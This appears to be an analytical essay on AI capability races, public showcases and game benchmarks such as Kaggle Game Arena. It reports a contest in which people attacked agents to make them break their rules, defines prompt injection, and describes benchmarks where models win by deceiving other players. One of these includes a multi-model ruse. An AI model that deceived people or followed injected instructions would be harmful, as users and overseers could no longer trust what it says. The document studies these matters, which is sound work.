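Ding proves that if a lab's only reason to publish is to make a shared accident less likely, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even though rivals sometimes speed up. An ordinary showcase doesn't reveal a fault that labs can fix, so it may speed rivals up without making anyone safer. But if it reveals a lead that is too large to close, a rival may stop trying to catch up.

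Evidence that labs respond to each other's progress is limited. Ding points out that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows how quickly a lab can react to news, but the work was on mathematics and did not necessarily take resources from safety. Public records cannot establish whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

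### Why restraint may require labs to see each other

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. A lab that slows down takes the risk that a rival won't, so each lab would need a way to tell whether the others were slowing down too.

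*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

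In the simplest version, the hazard (the rate at which a disaster might occur) is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that keeps pace with safety, so if both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below this amount, two level firms cannot stably keep pace with safety forever. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm would sometimes slow down even against a rival that always raced, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. If λ is between these two values, the firms can settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.

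For example, let α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so that the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm's payoff is 0.400 if both keep pace with safety and 0.345 if both race. Both would prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring this about if the other is determined to race.

A firm that agrees to slow down could secretly race with unreleased models. Its rival would find out and start racing only when the firm deployed them, and by then could never catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the payoff from secretly racing when the hazard is 0.9, with one unit of time defined as how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

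| Delay before the rival finds out | Payoff from secretly racing | Payoff from keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

The agreement can last only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61. If the hazard is lower, at 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09, because a firm that fears a disaster less has more reason to cheat. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff of 1, the firms can keep to the agreement however long the delay is, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

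Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it can be harmful in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Teams in the Armstrong model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to their rivals, so knowing that a rival is close only tells them how much safety they must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can retaliate, so each has a reason to keep its word. Some players in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han seemed to respond to their rivals in this way. But both players always saw the same information, so the experiment can't show what would happen if they could hide their progress.

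Labs would need regular information about each other's unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working within a company could provide it. METR, which tests AI systems, has already published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. A showcase can also reveal an unreleased model, as OpenAI's olympiad result did in 2025. But labs choose when to hold showcases, so a lab that was secretly racing could avoid holding one. Regular outside measurements would support an agreement much better than occasional announcements.

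Even fast and reliable monitoring might not stop a race in time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, because a firm that stops loses ground until its rival finds out. Faster detection makes stopping more attractive, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. When detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but they go too far by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

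In that model, firms also push the technology further when the contest is more decisive. In one example, the firms share a market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances. They stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if they always split the market evenly, but may continue until it reaches 0.8 if a firm's share depends moderately on being ahead. Each firm can already see immediately when the other stops, so better monitoring does not remove the danger created by rewarding the firm that is ahead.

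### How much danger does the contest add?

In all of these models, rewards for being ahead can make a race more dangerous, but the models don't show by how much. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the effect of the number of firms. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, and speed improves its chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence. When a fixed amount of industry resources is split among more firms, they shift some of it from safety to speed, which raises the risk of disaster. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches the goal.

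In the earlier budget example, each lab became slightly safer when the number of rivals rose, but every new lab had a full budget of its own. The effect of extra competitors therefore depends on whether they bring new resources or divide existing ones. It also depends on what firms can learn from each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the benefits of going first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that they may instead wait too long to learn from their rivals' experience.

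*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race among three labs, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs, and the chance of winning a commercial prize depends on who finishes first and by how much. In the main scenario, a race at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

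| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the research share that would maximise the labs' combined payoff. It nearly halts capability research, although growing computing power still lets the labs finish eventually. If the rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, they would finish in 30 months under the best version, with a 47% chance of catastrophe. The calculation leaves out consumers' benefits from better AI and any harm from a catastrophe beyond the labs' own losses, so it doesn't show which speed would be best for society.

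Labs go faster in a race than under the common rule because each wants to win the prize and each counts only a third of the extra hazard it creates. The other two labs bear the rest, which is an externality. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in a race and 6% under the common rule. Removing the contest lowers it to 12%, which is about 91% of that reduction.

But the contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. If the labs first have to count all the hazard they create, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Each cause increases the other's effect, because a lab that ignores most of the hazard responds more strongly to a prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

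The contest also matters less when the technology is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it is done first, and 44% on average over both orders.

These percentages don't measure how strongly the prize drives real labs, because Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and chose the contest's strength to produce that result. At 50%, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. With only their impatience and the externality, labs would accept any delay that reduced it by more than 0.0075 a month. The contest accounts for the difference because the model includes no other reason for labs to race. If real labs also hurry because of pride, pressure from investors or fear of China, the contest's strength in the model would include those effects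 too.

The assumed strength of the contest is moderate. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. But if the period at full speed were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make 50% the labs' best choice.

Gan also finds that one cautious lab cannot replace a common rule. If one lab adopted the rule's research share on its own, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. Devoting more computing power to safety would help, but it would also encourage labs to race faster. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would be 54%.

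Complete openness would remove both causes of racing in the model. If every lab immediately published its capability findings, nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them. In practice, a lab could keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use the ones it published. A showcase provides much less openness than this, because rivals learn what a system can do and that they are behind, but not how to build one.

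The prize in this model is commercial leadership, and public rank is only one possible part of it. Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much removing public rankings and showcases would matter. If they accounted for 19% of the contest's strength, the three labs would use 25% of their computing power for capability research without them, instead of 50%. The period would last 22 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%. If they accounted for only 1%, removing them would make almost no difference. The evidence from customers and share prices isn't enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

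## What showcases teach, and rules that make them safer

People learn from showcases what AI systems can do and how they fail. If public rankings make labs hurry, it may therefore be better to change the rules of showcases than to stop holding them.

### Failures that short tests miss

When Gemini played Pokémon Blue in 2025, its play got worse whenever its team was in danger. If its Pokémon ran low on health, or on the points that limit how often they can use their moves, the model kept writing in its reasoning that it needed to heal or escape. Sometimes it stopped using its route-planning tool until the danger passed. Google called this "agent panic" in its technical report and noted that Twitch viewers could tell when it was happening.

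PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* objected that the term makes the model seem human, when it may only be imitating patterns in its training data. The criticism of the name is fair, but the behaviour matters whatever its cause. If an agent that looks after a company's servers forgets its tools during an outage, it fails when the company needs it most. A more serious weakness is that Google gave no figures. A team is usually in danger in the harder parts of the game, so the difficulty may explain some of the bad play.

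The stream also revealed problems that Gemini's benchmark scores had not predicted. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, a blog post about Google's report, notes that Gemini did very well on tests of finding facts in long texts. But once its record of the game grew far beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. It also spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in a remake of the game. Google uses the term "context poisoning" for mistakes like this that get into the model's goals and summaries, where the model kept rereading them and could take a very long time to drop them.

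Long runs are good at revealing rare failures. If something goes wrong once every 50 hours on average, a one-hour test has about a 2% chance of catching it, while an 813-hour run, the length of Gemini's first, would include about 16 cases. A lab could learn as much from a long private run, but it could then keep the failures to itself. Google could not keep Gemini's failures private because Joel Zhang ran the stream independently and anyone could watch.

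### AlphaGo in Seoul

Public matches also reach people who never read technical reports. In Seoul in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Many experts had thought such a win was years away. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched worldwide.

On 17 March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, announced that the government would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years. She said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government on the plan told the New York Times that the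 match against Lee had been a kind of "Sputnik moment" for China.

This testimony is the best evidence that the match influenced policy, but both governments were already interested in AI. South Korea had funded a large AI project called Exobrain since 2013, and a five-year programme takes longer than two days to design. The match probably determined when Park made the announcement and how much attention it got, and it may have increased the sum. China had named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of 2015. Canada and France, which have no great attachment to Go, also launched national AI strategies in 2017 and 2018. South Korea and China would therefore probably have invested heavily without AlphaGo, though perhaps later.

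Funding also came much faster than regulation. South Korea's general law on AI took effect only in January 2026, almost ten years after the match. China's plan called for AI laws, ethical standards and safety assessments, but its main purpose was to build an industry.

It is harder to say whether the match drew new competitors into the race. DeepSeek, now one of China's best-known AI developers, grew out of a hedge fund, not a state programme, though it may have hired researchers trained at universities under the government's plans. Any extra competition has to be weighed against public awareness, since people can't ask for rules on a technology they have never heard of. The match's link to investment is much clearer than any link to safety policy.

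### Rules that make the comparison fairer

A common harness prevents a model from getting credit for its developer's software, but it may suit some models better than others, and customers may never use it. In *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) had ten models use the same harness to write programs that play the video game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, less than three weeks later, each model used its own company's harness. Astra took a clear lead, and Opus 5.5 tied with two others for third. McPheeters had also raised the models' reasoning effort and added new models, so the harness may not explain the change. Testing each model with both kinds of harness, under otherwise equal conditions, would separate the model's effect on the results from the harness's, at about twice the cost.

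Playing more games per match reduces the role of luck. In August 2025 Kaggle and Google DeepMind held a chess tournament for language models. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, eight models played knockout matches of up to four games. Suppose one model wins 60% of its games against each of the others, with no draws and one extra game to break a tied match. It would win a four-game match 68% of the time, but the whole tournament only 32% of the time, because that takes winning three matches in a row. With 40 games per match, it would win the tournament 74% of the time. The drawback is having to run ten times as many games.

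If labs must declare the number of attempts in advance and the average result is published, they gain nothing by showing only their best attempt. McPheeters had each model write five programs and reported the average rating. An average can hide how much the attempts varied, so organisers should publish every result as well. A lab can still practise in private and enter its best variant. On leaderboards that accept several models from one lab, a rule like You-Rank-We-Rank can remove the benefit of entering copies.

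A public log of interventions would let viewers see how much of a result was due to the developer. Labs may object that the log would reveal their prompts to rivals. It could also make engineers reluctant to stop a run that is going wrong, if viewers treated every interruption as a failure.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, dealt with a similar problem in its races for driverless cars. Every car had a remote stop device, and officials could pause a car without the delay counting against its time. In the 2005 race, they paused Stanford's car, the eventual winner, when it got too close to the car ahead. An AI showcase could likewise stop the clock while a developer investigates a warning sign, and count the developer's intervention as help only if it changes the system.

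Outside inspection can deter secret help if the chance of detection is high enough relative to the prize. It requires experts with no stake in the result, who can be hard to find. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association stripped the chess program Rybka of four world titles after a panel of programmers concluded that it contained code derived from other programs. Some panel members had written competing programs. Rybka's author denied the charge. The decision came four years after the first of those titles. Inspectors of AI labs would also need access to unreleased models, which no lab would want to give to a rival.

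An agreed announcement date removes the advantage of announcing a few days early. But it delays results that other people could use, and it binds only the labs that accept it, as the dispute over the 2025 mathematical olympiad showed. It can also shorten safety testing if labs launch products on the same day. The date should apply only to the results, so that each lab can release its model when it finishes testing.

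Shared prizes reduce the gap between first and second place. An organiser can divide prize money but not publicity, which is probably worth much more to a large lab. But the organiser can publish tiers instead of exact places, so that models with nearly equal results share first place. A lab with a slightly better model then gets no credit for it, which weakens the incentive to make small improvements. Journalists may also ignore the tiers and report whoever has the highest score.

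### Contests that require or score safety

The rules above make a contest fairer, but a fair contest can still draw resources away from safety. An organiser can counter this by setting a safety condition for entry, as DARPA did for its 2007 Urban Challenge. Driverless cars in that contest shared the streets of a former air force base with other traffic and had to obey California's traffic laws. Thirty-five teams came to the qualifying tests. DARPA had planned to admit 20 to the final but judged only 11 good enough, and 6 finished.

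A condition like this can benefit the competitors too. In the toy model of two labs that divide a budget between performance and safety, a prize gap of 12 led each lab to spend 25% on safety and left each with a payoff of about 4.6. If the organiser admitted only labs that spent at least 40% on safety, both would spend exactly 40%, each would still win half the time, and each lab's payoff would rise to about 5.1.

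But neither lab would have a reason to go beyond 40%, and a real organiser would also have to check compliance. Officials could see whether a car ran a stop sign, but spending on safety is easy to misreport and is a poor measure of how safe a model is.

A scored safety track rewards improvement beyond the minimum. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute held a public contest to make AI agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Prizes gave the attackers a reason to keep looking for failures that a developer might prefer not to find. The results also made it possible to compare how well the models resisted.

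Labs do compete on such comparisons. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it used results from a Gray Swan benchmark to advertise the model's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. This resistance mainly protects the model's own users. Arena's Alignment Index also covers unauthorised actions, which can harm other people.

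Organisers can also change how many points safety is worth. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, teams could earn up to two points for proving that software had a security flaw, but up to six for repairing it. This scoring favoured systems that help defenders, but it did not test whether the systems themselves were safe, so it is only a partial model for a safety track.

A game could also test whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had models play a version of chess in which a player wins by capturing a secretly chosen piece. Before each move, the model had to estimate where that piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures in which it had thought the piece more than 50% likely to be the right one, and it was correct only once. These cases may be unusually hard, because players try to keep the important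 piece out of reach. But a model can be this overconfident and still win, so a ranking based only on wins would not show it. Such overconfidence is also a safety concern, because many companies let an agent act without approval when it reports high confidence.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle Game Arena follows many of these rules. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) describes how the platform works and gives results for chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the liars among them. The organisers chose leading models, as of February 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

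| Rule | Game Arena's practice |
|---|---|
| Common harness | Each game has one text-based harness for all models, without outside tools |
| Repeated games | Each pair plays 40 chess games or 20,000 poker hands; Werewolf has about 31,500 games in total |
| Declared attempts | The organisers choose the models and use the versions available to the public |
| Log of interventions | Play is automatic, and the organisers publish a record of every move |
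| Outside inspection | Anyone can examine the code, prompts and data, but Google runs the contest |
| Agreed date | The organisers decide when to publish the rankings |
| Shared prizes | Each game has its own ranking |
| Safety condition or score | None |

In chess, the harness gives the model the position and the moves so far, but not a list of legal moves. A model that suggests an illegal move gets three more tries and loses the game if none of them is legal. Each model plays white in half of its 40 games against each opponent.

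Poker involves much more luck, so the organisers deal every sequence of cards twice and have the models swap hands the second time. Each of the ten models played about 180,000 hands. GPT-5.2 won an average of 47 big blinds (a fixed minimum bet) per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 7 either way. In PokerBattle, an earlier contest between language models, each model played only about 3,800 hands. With so few hands, the margin would have been about 48, too wide to be confident that GPT-5.2 was better than a break-even player.

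| Game | Leader, February 2026 | Best model from another lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Elo rating) | Gemini 3 Pro, 1325 | o3, 1009 |
| Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | GPT-5.2, +47 | Grok 4, +27 |
| Werewolf (rating based on win rates) | Gemini 3 Pro, +0.10% | GPT-5.2, −1.12% |

The chess gap implies that Gemini 3 Pro would score about 86% against o3. Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Flash was too small to be reliable, and Flash led when the organisers started the games from a variety of openings. The broadcasts showed only a small part of the play, through knockout brackets and selected matches, while the rankings came from games in which every model played every other.

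The standings have changed since then. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter about benchmarks, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 entered the poker ranking in second place in March 2026, with 32 big blinds per 100 hands. In early April, the newsletter reported that GPT-5.4 had overtaken Gemini 3 Pro in Werewolf. On 15 August, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a chess score of 1367, the highest of the three ranked models that Joshi tested.

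By November, Game Arena had grown to ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a scheduler that schedules fewer games between models whose order is already clear and concentrates on pairs still in doubt. This cut the number of games by about 62%. The organisers also added a ranking that combines all ten games and weights them equally, however often the models play each one.

### Google as host and competitor

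*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced on 2 February 2026 that Gemini models held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. It called Game Arena "independent", although Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind and Google owns Kaggle, which runs Game Arena. The poker ranking was due two days later, after a livestreamed final. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Flash led "all rankings", but they finished eighth and sixth out of ten in poker.

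There is little reason to think Google falsified the results. OpenAI's o3 won the 2025 chess tournament, as Chessdom reported, and GPT-5.2 led in poker. A separate chess leaderboard also had Gemini models in first place in April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), so Gemini's lead in chess looks real.

A host can also favour its own models without falsifying anything, and perhaps without meaning to. Google's staff helped choose the games, and its developers could have trained Gemini on them before other labs knew which games would be used. The organisers also adjusted the rules of Werewolf because the villagers won too often. They tested each set of rules in 500 games with Gemini 3 Pro playing every role, and chose a set that reduced the villagers' win rate from 73% to 57%. Rules balanced for Gemini may suit its style of play, though the results don't show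 that they do.

The number of games also changed. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred chess matches between every pair of models, but the organisers later said that each pair had played 40 or more. Cost may well explain this, but an organiser that can stop early could stop when its own model is ahead, so it should fix the number in advance and keep to it.

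Open code makes some of these concerns easy to check. Anyone can recalculate the rankings from the published games, run new matches, or test the balance of Werewolf with another lab's model. But the code can't show why Google chose these games or what it trained Gemini on, and a full set of new matches would be expensive. A committee from several labs could choose the games and announce them to everyone at the same time. No single lab would control the choice, though each might argue for games that suit its own models.

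### When a contest rewards lying

Game Arena has no safety score, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues present Werewolf as useful for safety research. Eight models play each game. Two are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a villager each night and must avoid suspicion during the day. The other six debate and vote on whom to expel. The game therefore tests, without harming anyone, how well a model can deceive others and detect deception.

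It also rewards deception, because a model can improve its rating by lying better. The rating uses each model's win rate in each role. If v(A, r) is model A's win rate in role r, its margin over model B is

v(A, r) − v(B, r).

The organisers average these margins, giving more weight to roles in which the models differ most. Werewolves fill a quarter of the seats, but if models differed most in that role, skill at deception would count for more than a quarter of the rating.

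Models are improving quickly at games of this kind. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to survive the good team's questions. The ratings imply that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would win 92% of its games against Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. This figure covers play on both teams, so it reflects skill at catching liars as well as lying. In one game, Astra played the whole evil team, and one evil player suggested that the team's leader accuse it of being evil. The good team executed that player, discovered that it had been evil, and trusted the leader for the rest of the game.

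Everyone expects lies in such a game, so a high score does not show that a model is dishonest. But labs might train their models to win, and the habit of lying might carry over to other tasks. A game can also reward different behaviour from what users want. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) put eleven models into a simulated fight for survival. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the 30 games, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances. Liang argued that Claude's behaviour would be preferable in most real uses.

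Organisers could keep Werewolf as a test without rewarding deception. They could rank models only by how well they play as villagers, with the same model always playing the werewolves. They could report each model's skill as a werewolf separately, as a possible danger. Game Arena already records results by role, so this would require few changes.

### Could a fairer contest be more dangerous?

Better rules make the contest more decisive, because the ranking depends more on ability. Playing 40 games instead of 4 reduces the noise in the average result by a factor of about three. According to Lazear and Rosen's formula, two equal labs would then make about three times as much effort for the same prize gap, as long as luck still mattered enough for the formula to hold. If the extra effort displaced safety work, the fairer contest would do more harm than the noisier one. The models of AI races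 also imply that a close race is more dangerous when it is more decisive.

This objection is strongest against rules that reduce luck. Rules against hidden attempts can save effort, because a lab that can't publish only the best of ten attempts has no reason to run the other nine. A common harness also saves each lab from building its own for every game.

Even if a rule reduces luck, organisers can offset this by narrowing the prize gap. If the noise and the prize gap both fall by half, effort in the formula stays the same. Tiers can help with this, but they need a fixed width, such as 100 rating points. Otherwise, more games would let organisers separate models that used to share a tier.

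Two of Game Arena's recent changes could increase the pressure. A combined ranking gives labs an overall first place to compete for, as well as one in each game. The new scheduler mostly matches models that are hard to rank against each other, and knowing the exact order of such closely matched models may be most dangerous.

In a safety track, by contrast, greater decisiveness helps, because labs have more reason to improve safety when even a small improvement reliably raises their score. An organiser with a limited budget should therefore repeat the safety tests before paying for more precision at the top of the capability ranking.

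Labs that had agreed to slow down would still need precise measurements of each other's capabilities. An outside evaluator could share these measurements privately with the labs and publish only broad capability tiers.
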